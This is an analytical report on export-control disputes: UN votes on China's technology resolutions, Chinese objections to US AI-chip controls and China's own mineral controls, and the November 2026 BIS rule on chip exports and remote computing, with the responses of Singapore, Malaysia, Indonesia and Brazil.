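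Singapore, by contrast, voted in favour in 2021 because it considered the text compatible with the non-proliferation regimes, which it wanted to be robust without hampering legitimate trade. Indonesia, which also voted in favour, noted that it belonged to no such regime and said it would not make premature judgements. Neither was accusing the suppliers of running a cartel, but their votes count the same as Iran's in the totals.

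Many supporters gave no explanation. Only ten of the 27 co-sponsors of the 2021 resolution have a reply in the Secretary-General's report, and none of the 13 African co-sponsors does. Egypt and Kenya were the only African governments to reply. Small foreign ministries may have had more urgent work, but the resolution asked specifically for examples of undue restrictions, so a government that had suffered a serious refusal had good reason to describe it.

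### Did the replies contain any evidence?

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same report. The American delegate told the First Committee in 2022 that his delegation had reviewed every reply and found no example of the non-proliferation regime hampering a country's economic development. The Czech delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the report had found no evidence of excessive controls. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in 2024 that the report listed "many specific examples" of undue restrictions.

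The European claim overstates the report's authority, because the UN Secretariat compiled governments' replies and made no findings of its own. The American delegate added that half of those who replied disagreed with the resolution's premise. That was predictable, because 16 of the 32 governments that replied were Western states or their allies in Asia and the Pacific.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a restriction. Egypt objected to a condition on trade. A buyer who can't meet a condition, or won't on principle, goes without the goods even if the exporter never refuses a licence. Someone looking only for refusals will therefore miss much of what the critics object to.

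Australia, which chairs the Australia Group on chemical and biological exports, made the fullest case for the suppliers. Its reply to the United Nations argued that there was no evidence that cooperation within any regime had ever led a supplier to deny an export for peaceful purposes. Members of its group refuse a listed item only when their own licensing authorities see an unacceptable risk that it will end up in a suspected weapons programme. Australia added that membership does not entitle a country to buy controlled goods and that the group does not discriminate between members and non-members.

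This defence relies on the exporter's own assessment. If officials misjudge a civilian buyer and refuse the sale, they will record a suspected weapons risk, not the denial of a peaceful export. Outsiders can't easily check, because the NSG does not publish figures on the licences its members grant or refuse. The group said in a 2022 paper that "few" members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been refused listed items and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. That suggests refusals are rare, but the claim comes from the suppliers and includes no numbers.

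China has not filled the gap either. Its ministry answers the suppliers' argument that export controls affect less than 1% of world trade by saying that this 1% consists of the most advanced equipment, which poorer countries need to catch up. The reply is reasonable, since a small share of trade can matter a great deal. The ministry also asserts that most refused applications come from developing countries, but provides no data.

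### Why others opposed or abstained

Many Western governments abstain on Assembly texts that they consider one-sided, but they voted against this resolution, largely because they thought it presupposed its conclusion. In 2021 Switzerland objected to the two paragraphs asking for governments' views and a report, saying they wrongly challenged the legitimacy of the export control regimes. The paragraph asking for views invited states to identify "undue restrictions" and so assumed that they existed.

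New Zealand voted against the resolution again in 2024. In an explanation published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade as *United Nations General Assembly*, it denied that exporters impose undue restrictions and that unilateral coercive measures violate international law. Despite that year's changes to the text, it still believed the resolution would undermine the regimes. It also saw no evidence that removing the regimes would help sustainable development, but this is somewhat beside the point because the resolution does not propose removing them.

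Australia argued that opening the regimes to everyone would lead governments to share less intelligence about suspicious buyers, and that licensing officers with less information would be more cautious and refuse more sales, including harmless ones. This seems plausible as an objection to the 2021 demand that the regimes be open to every state. It is weaker against the 2024 wording, which would let the regimes keep discussions of such buyers closed.

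Australia also proposed an alternative: the UN would help states build their own export controls, starting with the states where better controls would do most to reduce proliferation. This would help a new exporter of sensitive goods but do little for a buyer who objects to another country's controls.

Most of the governments that abstained in 2021 agreed with part of the text. Brazil supported the right to technology but also valued existing controls against weapons of mass destruction, and regretted that China had not accepted other delegations' proposals for a more balanced text. It voted in favor in 2024, after the language on membership was softened, though the voting record alone does not show that this was the reason. Chile said it would always support the regimes. The Philippines said that controls must not unduly restrict peaceful trade and that in its view the regimes did not. Argentina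 argued that suppliers had made their arrangements outside the UN because states had failed to agree on any inside it. These developing countries have an interest in easier access to technology, and in 2021 they did not regard the existing regimes as the problem.

### Are the votes about chips?

The resolutions of 2021, 2022 and 2024 never mention chips. According to Maletta and colleagues, several states and commentators nevertheless believe China's main purpose was to discredit the American-led controls on semiconductors and other advanced technology. By 2024 opponents were more willing to say openly that China's trade grievances were behind the resolutions.

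China may well have had that motive, but the other supporters didn't necessarily share it. The Assembly first voted in December 2021, ten months before the United States imposed its first broad chip controls, so the 78 states that voted in favour cannot have been judging those controls. Narrower restrictions, such as the Dutch one on extreme ultraviolet machines, already existed. The 2022 and 2024 votes did come after the US controls, and the phrase "increasing" restrictions fits what happened to chip exports between those votes, but it also fits Western sanctions on Russia, which co-sponsored the first resolution.

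The suppliers' defence doesn't fully apply to chips either. Australia defended regimes that try to keep goods out of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The American chip rules have wider military aims and depend heavily on the buyer's country. Someone could accept everything Australia said about its own group and still consider the chip controls discriminatory.

China made the connection to AI more explicit in 2026. Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, reported in *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) that the First Committee had approved a new text on 31 October, Beijing time. A foreign ministry spokeswoman called it China's fourth submission since 2021, which means there was none in 2025. The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time. Wan and Cao (2026) reported in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, then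 spoke of AI widening the technological gap between North and South. He said the vote showed that abusing export controls and building a technological "iron curtain" were unpopular.

Guo said that a large majority had again voted in favour but gave no figures, so his statement does not show whether support grew after 2024. According to the ministry's summary, as reported by Yicai, states would avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations under the new text. This is essentially the 2021 formula, and a government can vote for it while believing that no country's chip controls conflict with such obligations.

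## What does China charge against chip controls, and how is it answered?

China left chips out of its first three UN resolutions but mentioned them when the Secretary-General asked governments for their views. Its reply, *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022), contains most of the arguments Chinese officials have used since. China published it in April 2022, six months before the first broad American chip controls, so the ministry was reacting to earlier measures such as the American restrictions on Huawei. The ministry blamed "certain countries" without naming them.

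The ministry's main claim was that these countries use non-proliferation and national security as a pretext for a geopolitical contest over technology. It complained that they stretch catch-all rules to cover ordinary trade, keep discriminatory blacklists and apply their own laws to other countries' companies. It listed semiconductors and artificial intelligence among the fields where they restrict or block technology transfer.

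The ministry affirmed that every country has a sovereign right to control exports, and it credited the four supplier regimes with "important roles" in non-proliferation. But it pointed out that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have declared that they will not target any state or group of states or impede genuine civilian trade. This is a better argument than a general complaint about clubs, because the suppliers wrote the standard themselves and controls designed around one country plainly fail it. Suppliers can answer that the chip controls are not a Wassenaar measure. That is mostly true, but it means they acted outside the forum where they had made the promise.

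The ministry also accused "certain countries" of forming "small cliques" and of trying to turn the regimes into a new COCOM. COCOM was the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. It closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, included Russia from the start. This comparison is the closest the Chinese paper comes to the word "cartel". It fits the chip controls' target better than their organisation, since COCOM's members agreed on common lists and could veto one another's exceptions.

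### Ordinary trade and catch-all rules

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) use their catch-all clause when they suspect that an unlisted item is going to a weapons programme. The American chip rules of October 2022 require a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even a pump or a valve, if the exporter knows that it will help to make chips at an advanced factory in China. They apply even if nobody suspects the factory of working for the army. The American reasoning is that a factory able to make advanced chips can make them for weapons as well as for phones, and needs pumps to do either. The ministry's complaint about ordinary trade therefore describes this rule accurately, although the complaint predates it.

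In August 2025, the US Commerce Department withdrew a standing permission that had let the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel receive American equipment without a licence for each shipment. MOFCOM, China's Ministry of Commerce, called the move "driven by selfishness" and said it had turned export controls into a tool. American officials had said the withdrawal closed a loophole that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. This commercial reason supports the Chinese complaint better than anything in the ministry's statement.

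### Is China a special case?

China's Ministry of Commerce often calls the controls discriminatory. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reported the ministry's demand on 4 June 2026 that Washington stop "discriminatory measures against China". The demand came after American officials had moved to close what they saw as further loopholes in the chip rules.

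China's Foreign Trade Law lets the country retaliate against discriminatory trade restrictions. In September 2025, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) used that law to open an "anti-discrimination investigation" into American chip measures, making it responsible for judging its own accusation.

The American rules apply to a group of arms-embargoed countries, so the accusation is slightly wrong if taken literally. But no other country in that group has a chip industry or AI companies on China's scale, and American officials have not hidden that China is the main target. The stronger defence is that a supplier may treat one country differently if that country differs in a relevant way.

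American officials point to military–civil fusion as the difference. This is China's national strategy of moving technology, people and facilities between its civilian and defence sectors. As SIPRI summarises their argument, the strategy makes it necessary to treat every export to China as a potential transfer to its defence industry. If a company cannot refuse the army, a supplier learns little from the company's stated use for a chip. Nor can anyone verify that use later, because no international agency inspects data centres as the IAEA inspects reactors.

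There is some evidence that American chips reach the Chinese military. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University reported that nearly all of the 97 AI chips they could identify in public records of Chinese military purchases were American designs. The records dated from 2020, before the broad controls, and covered only purchases the military had made public. They show that diversion to military users is a real risk but give little indication of how often a chip sold to a Chinese shop or hospital ends up with the army.

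China's policy of military–civil fusion is also weaker evidence than American officials need, because Beijing's desire for civilian companies to serve the army does not establish that a particular company does. The American military uses civilian AI companies too. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This does not make the American fear unreasonable, since a state may decline to arm a rival even if the rival is only doing what the state does itself. But that argument justifies the controls on the ground that China is a rival, rather than that it has broken a rule.

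The comparison with nuclear trade works against the chip controls on this point. In most cases, a state can buy a reactor if it promises not to build a nuclear weapon and accepts inspectors, but there is no similar promise that China could make and keep in order to buy the most advanced chips.

### The warning about Huawei chips

The dispute has been about what American and allied companies may sell, but in May 2025 the United States also warned the world against using chips that a Chinese company had designed.

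BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three of Huawei's Ascend AI processors: the 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item that is subject to American export rules if they know that it is connected with a violation of them. BIS applied it to the Chinese chips in several steps:

1. An advanced Chinese chip probably falls under the foreign direct product rule, because its design or production relied on American technology.
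2. The designer probably needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory probably needed one to send back the finished chips.
3. Unless someone obtained those licences, the chip's production probably involved a violation.
4. Anyone who now uses the chip without permission from BIS therefore risks fines, loss of export privileges or imprisonment.

The reasoning resembles the law on stolen goods, under which a buyer can be liable for a theft that someone else committed. But BIS presumes the original offence instead of proving it for each chip. It tells buyers to ask their supplier to confirm that the licences exist, which Huawei is unlikely to be able to do. The only stated exception is for people who obtain a chip solely to test its capabilities.

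China's first complaint was about the geographic reach of the American guidance. According to CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could break American rules. The Ministry of Commerce said on 19 May that Washington had since changed the wording but not the substance. The ministry was right on this point, because the guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad".

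Two days later the ministry widened the argument. Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025) reports its statement that the American move deprives other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and industries such as AI. China has an interest in saying this, because Huawei wants foreign customers, but it is still the strongest part of the Chinese case. If a supplier only refuses to sell, the buyer can look elsewhere, whereas a country that cannot get a licence for Nvidia's chips faces an American threat if it turns to the main Chinese alternative.

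The United States replies that other countries remain free to develop AI with chips made without breaching a licence, and that it may set conditions on its own technology. That freedom is narrow for now, because practically every advanced chip factory depends on American technology.

The ministry's statement also warned that anyone who helps to enforce the American restrictions risks violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as Wang (2025) reported in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains that Article 12 of that law forbids any organisation to carry out a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese companies. The law offers no waiver and doesn't define what counts as carrying out such a measure. Courts had rarely applied the article. Geopolitechs knew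 of one public case, in which a European company had withheld nearly 100 million yuan from a Chinese shipbuilder because of American sanctions. But a foreign company operating in China could now face American penalties for using Ascend chips. China, while defending other countries' freedom to choose, was threatening to penalise such companies if they gave the chips up on American advice.

### Exclusive groups in AI

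China makes a similar objection in its proposals for governing AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposes both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI and technological monopolies that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. In these texts, China promises other states a voice but does not specify who would supply them with chips, or on what terms.

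More recently, China has complained about one dominant state. In July 2026, senior American officials threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. MOFCOM called this "AI hegemonism" and accused Washington of double standards, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It added that some Chinese models already led in certain capabilities. If so, the chip controls have not stopped China's AI development, but they could still be unjustified.

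### Renting chips abroad

The interim rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 extended the controls further into third countries by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, it also covers data centres abroad that provide significant computing capacity to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain approval.

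BIS justified the new licences by citing a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to China, according to Rediff's *China slams US chip curbs ahead of Trump's APEC summit visit* (2026). In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by calling this coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for applying American law abroad. The Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

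The word "diversion" covers only part of what the rule does. Someone who smuggles a chip from Malaysia into China has diverted it. But a Chinese company that rented time on the same chip in a Malaysian data centre was generally acting legally, which is why people called the practice a loophole. When BIS closed it, BIS went from keeping chips out of China to limiting what Chinese companies may compute anywhere. The security argument is that China's army could use a model trained in Malaysia as easily as one trained in Shanghai. But that argument applies to companies because they are headquartered in China, whether or not they have ties to the army.

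One exemption covers certain recommendation systems that online retailers and social media platforms use. Officials can evidently separate some civilian uses from the rest, which weakens the claim that military–civil fusion forces them to treat every Chinese customer alike. Another exemption covers qualifying shipments in the five countries to companies with American headquarters or parents, if they report them. An American company in Singapore can therefore receive chips without the licence that a Singaporean competitor needs. BIS may find American companies easier to supervise, but the exemption still depends on who the buyer is, which is the basis of the discrimination charge.

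### American officials on keeping a lead

Some of China's best evidence about the motive for the controls comes from American officials. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, told a defence forum that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and could not let it catch up.

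Both were speaking about national security, and a lead in chips and AI does matter for weapons and intelligence. But keeping a lead is a broader aim than preventing diversion, which only requires judging whether a particular buyer will misuse a particular chip. A government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to refuse the chip even to a buyer who would never misuse it.

The evidence for a commercial motive is more mixed. In July 2025, when Washington was about to let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That was a reason to sell, and the government's later decision to take a share of the revenue from some licensed sales also suggests that it wasn't thinking only of military risk. But American companies have lost customers in one of their largest markets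 because of the controls, and Nvidia has publicly opposed them, which suggests that enriching the American chip industry wasn't the main aim.

"Pretext" implies that officials don't believe their stated security reason, and these statements don't support that. They do suggest that American officials count staying ahead of China as part of security. Beijing calls the same policy containment, so the two governments disagree more about whether the controls' aim is legitimate than about what it is.

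### China's own export controls

China is also a supplier with chokepoints of its own. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in some chips.

China Daily's *China's Export Controls* (2021), a government white paper, presents the country as a willing participant in the supplier regimes. As a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China updates its nuclear control lists to match the group's. It applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members have never admitted China. The paper's account of the regimes ends with the statement that China "opposes discriminatory approaches".

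China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, has several features of a kind that the foreign ministry would criticise sixteen months later. Its purpose is to protect "national security and interests", a wider aim than stopping the spread of weapons. It has a catch-all clause and provides for penalties on people and organisations outside China. It also allows reciprocal measures against any country that "abuses" export controls to China's detriment.

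China has used these powers repeatedly. At the beginning of December 2026 its main technology-related controls stood as follows:

| Control | Destination | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | All countries | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to military users (December 2024) | United States | In force |
| Near-total ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (December 2024) | United States | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
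| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | All countries | In force |
| Wider rare-earth rules (October 2025) | All countries, including some foreign-made goods | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for certain legged robots (November 2026) | All countries | Due to start on 29 December 2026 |

The October 2025 rare-earth rules came closest to the American model. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or if they were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. These tests closely resemble the American *de minimis* and foreign direct product rules. Chinese officials would also have decided case by case whether to allow supplies for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses.

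Beijing suspended the rules for a year in November 2025, after Xi and President Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, Reuters reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The rules have not been repealed, and the suspension now ends on the same day as the trade truce between the two countries.

The December 2024 ban on selling gallium and germanium to American buyers is suspended on a separate timetable, and the new suspension began on 28 November, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, read the suspension as a pause in restrictions specific to the United States, not the end of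 China's control system. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirmed that the pause never covered the separate ban on sales to the American military.

China is still adding controls. On 30 November 2026, the Ministry of Commerce announced controls on certain robots, including heavy four-legged machines that can run at 20 kilometres an hour. In Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026), the ministry argued, much as an American official might, that the robots can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal and that controlling dual-use goods is "consistent with international practice". The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) reports that China accounted for 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of the year. It also cites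 Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, who says that Beijing methodically identifies technologies in which Chinese producers are important and puts controls on them.

### What the inconsistency proves

China's export controls are inconsistent with its objections to other countries' controls. Having controls isn't hypocritical in itself, because China has never claimed that all export controls are wrong. But it objects to measures that single out one country while maintaining a near-total ban on selling certain metals to the United States. Its rare-earth rules would also have reached exports between two other countries, although it objects to long-arm jurisdiction. On 1 October 2026, its UN ambassador spoke for 28 states in demanding an unconditional end to all unilateral coercive measures, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at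 UN* (2026). Any even-handed definition of such measures would include China's own ban on metals.

Chinese officials can answer that they were retaliating, and the chronology partly supports them. VOA notes that observers widely saw the December 2024 restrictions as a response to new American chip controls. In June 2026, MOFCOM (2026) described its export restrictions on ten American entities as a response to an American blacklist, though it cited national security and non-proliferation in the same sentence. In August it tightened export controls on drone components bound for the United States, part of a package of countermeasures it called "generally restrained" (Global Times, *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained*, 2026).

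However, retaliation is a poor excuse for the October 2025 rare-earth rules. They would have applied to companies worldwide, including those in countries that had placed no controls on China. They also make it hard to believe that Beijing objects to long-arm jurisdiction on principle.

China has been ready to suspend controls during trade talks, and a government that can suspend a restriction in return for lower tariffs probably didn't consider it essential to its security. The same reasoning applies to the United States. As part of the same truce, it suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it.

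None of this answers the Chinese argument. If it is wrong to penalise a company in a third country for using a Huawei chip, it remains wrong even though China has threatened to do something similar with rare earths. China's conduct gives other states good reason to doubt that it would treat them better if it held the main chokepoints in chipmaking, but no reason to accept the American rules. A state with no chokepoint of its own can make the same objections to both governments without contradicting itself.

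## What do countries caught between the United States and China say?

Since 19 November 2026, most buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have needed an American licence for advanced AI chips, because BIS sees a risk that the chips will be diverted to China. These countries hold no chokepoint and are not the target of the American chip controls. All five belong to the Group of 77, and all except Brazil, which is an observer, belong to the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM).

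### Two controls in one rule

The November rule contains two separate controls, which some press reports ran together.

The five-country licence covers advanced chips, and servers containing them, sent to or moved within any of the five countries, whatever the buyer wants them for, according to another law firm's alert, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exemption for American-owned buyers depends on the supplier sending BIS a monthly report, which, according to the National Law Review (2026), must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product and its performance, the quantity and the date.

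The data-centre control applies worldwide and depends on who uses the computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the hardware is going to a data centre that gives companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". American-owned data centres are not exempt. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the control covers indirect customers, such as a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one. It also applies after the sale. If an operator bought its chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved.

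BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed a bill, which has not become law, to extend its authority to remote access. The law firm WilmerHale therefore questions whether US law gives BIS the authority for every part of the rule.

BIS decides applications for the five countries case by case. It weighs American security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls, and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A&O Shearman reports that, under the same rule, applications for two groups of countries that Washington has long monitored because of concerns about security and missile technology start from a presumption of approval. Saudi Arabia is in one of those groups. Singapore doesn't get the presumption, even though it has joined a US-backed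 supply-chain declaration.

The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the five. *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Diario de Pernambuco, reports that the rule also provides for measures against states that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, controls on other kinds of chips and a lower standing in the American licensing system. None of the five had a formal say beforehand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS used a procedure that let it skip prior notice and comment. The rule is already in force, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

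The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have given 18 close partners nearly free access to advanced chips and arms-embargoed countries almost none. It would have capped supply to a large middle tier, which included all five of these countries. Poland objected publicly to its place in the middle tier, as did the European Commission on behalf of the EU members there. In May 2025, amid what Morrison Foerster describes as protests from industry, partners and allies, Washington announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

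### What 12 million units amounts to

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of computing power that BIS has used in its chip rules since October 2023. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The bit length is the size of the numbers. Manufacturers usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so their published speeds already include the 2, and TPP is the published speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

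The most common data-centre version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data and which the formula ignores.) The arithmetic is then:

- one H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP
- the threshold in H100s: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is roughly 750 chips, or 95 standard servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP per chip, reaches the threshold at around 330 chips. Because the TPP threshold is fixed, each new generation will need fewer chips to reach it.

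The law firm WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, as a low-volume order. The threshold of 758 H100s is also small compared with the clusters that train leading models, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which started in 2024 with 100,000. It will therefore apply to many mid-sized rentals as well as the large training runs that worry American officials most.

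### Two data centres in Malaysia

Suppose two data centres in Malaysia each order 100 servers, each with eight H100s, for a total of 800 chips per data centre with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 12.7 million. A Malaysian company owns one data centre and an American company owns the other. Both companies plan to serve only Malaysian banks and hospitals.

The Malaysian-owned centre must wait for a licence, while the American-owned one can take delivery as soon as the servers are ready. Its supplier reports the sale to BIS the following month.

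Suppose the American-owned centre rents 300 of its chips to a Chinese games company. That comes to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold. It is also less than half of the centre's computing power, so an older BIS licensing rule for centres whose main remote user is a Chinese company does not apply. Nobody needs a licence unless some other restriction applies or the centre is linked to others that serve Chinese customers. The Malaysian-owned centre needed a licence even though it had no Chinese customers. The data-centre control would require one for the American-owned centre only if it rented more than 757 of its chips to Chinese companies.

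Even before the November rule, a Chinese-owned centre in Malaysia would have needed a licence. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), an alert on May 2026 BIS guidance, explains that the requirement has applied since November 2023 to subsidiaries of companies based in arms-embargoed countries, wherever the subsidiaries are located. Ownership was thus already a criterion for refusing chips to companies from the targeted states. The November rule uses ownership to distinguish among companies from states that are not targets.

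### Is ownership a fair proxy for diversion risk?

There is a sensible argument for the exemption, since ownership is a fair guide to how easily American officials can find out what happened to a chip and punish someone for it. BIS can demand records from an American parent company, fine it and refer its managers for prosecution, and the parent has a great deal to lose. BIS has fewer ways to investigate a Malaysian company with no American assets, although it can cut that company off from future supplies.

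American ownership of a data centre is a poor guide to whether its chips will be diverted. That depends on who rents the machines, who can physically remove them and whether anyone checks. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, allegedly using a front company in Florida. The case supports BIS's worry about the route but not its confidence in American ownership. The exemption also does not require an American-owned data centre to have better physical security than its Malaysian competitor or to know its customers better.

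The licensing criteria that the National Law Review lists are mostly about the country, which adds to the problem. A careful Malaysian operator could wait longer, or be refused, because BIS is unhappy with Malaysian customs. BIS could instead approve individual data centres on their security and customer checks, whoever owns them. The November rule abolished a programme of this kind for data centres, though a more general scheme for approving trusted buyers remains. BIS could also let local companies file monthly reports instead of getting a licence, on the same terms as American companies.

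So ownership is defensible as an administrative shortcut, but not as a measure of diversion risk. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage over local ones, whether or not BIS intended that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's aim as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions, and also commits the United States to promoting the worldwide use of American technology. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) A few days later, President Trump made the aim even less clear by threatening a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026).

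### How the five governments responded

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, by offering to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. In The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, he said the government already tracks where those chips are and had helped with an American inspection in June 2025. But he also said, in The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*, that "we are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries". Companies that use Singapore to get around such controls would still face firm action.

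That distinction may be hard to maintain now that BIS considers coordination on enforcement when it decides on licences. If Singapore declines to enforce American law, its companies may find licences harder to get.

Wong also disputed the impression that Singapore absorbs huge numbers of chips. In the third quarter of 2024, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but products shipped there accounted for less than 1%. Multinational companies often pay through a Singapore office for equipment they install elsewhere, so the gap doesn't prove diversion. But this practice makes the chips harder to track, which is a reason for the American concern.

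Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company based there, since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said the investigators got very little help from Supermicro, the American company they believe was involved in the transactions, and told their American counterparts so. She would not speculate about why American agencies might withhold information, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. If her account is right, part of the difficulty in tracing these servers lay in the United States. The two governments have since agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

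Malaysia was more compliant. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for clarification and said his ministry would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told an interviewer "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He said Malaysia had not approved the shipments in question and was tightening its controls. Malaysia had already started requiring permits for re-exporting American AI chips in July 2025.

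Amir played down the economic harm, partly because Western companies run most of the largest data centres in Malaysia. Many of those will qualify for the American exemption, so the five-country licence probably burdens mainly smaller local firms. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, which assumes six months of disruption and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

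Indonesia's government came closer to an argument of principle. In The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026), Meutya Hafid, the digital minister, said that her country's use of AI chips breaks no international law, that it is a friend of the United States and that it has consistently been "nonaligned". The appeal to international law doesn't quite answer the American case, since BIS accuses Indonesia of being a risky destination, not of breaking a treaty. But it does make clear that Indonesia sees no obligation to follow American rules on who may use a computer in Jakarta.

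In practice Indonesia is moving towards those rules. Jawa Pos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) reported that on 27 November Meutya announced a common position across ministries, talks with Washington on licensing, and stronger enforcement at home. Her ministry wants data-centre operators to know who their customers are and what they are computing, which is close to what BIS now expects of operators. The government communications agency had asked for "technical dialogue" to preserve access for legitimate commercial use, in a statement to CNA (*US AI chip export curbs*). An Indonesian researcher told CNA that investors who once had to comply only with Indonesian regulations must now comply with American ones too.

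Brazil has said the least on the record. Unnamed officials told Folha de Pernambuco (*Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*) that the government had not ruled out negotiating or contesting the rule, but was not especially worried and had decided nothing. Brazil's inclusion is also the hardest to explain, because the publicly known investigations are mostly about South-east Asia, and Brazil has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) since 1996, so it has long experience controlling sensitive exports.

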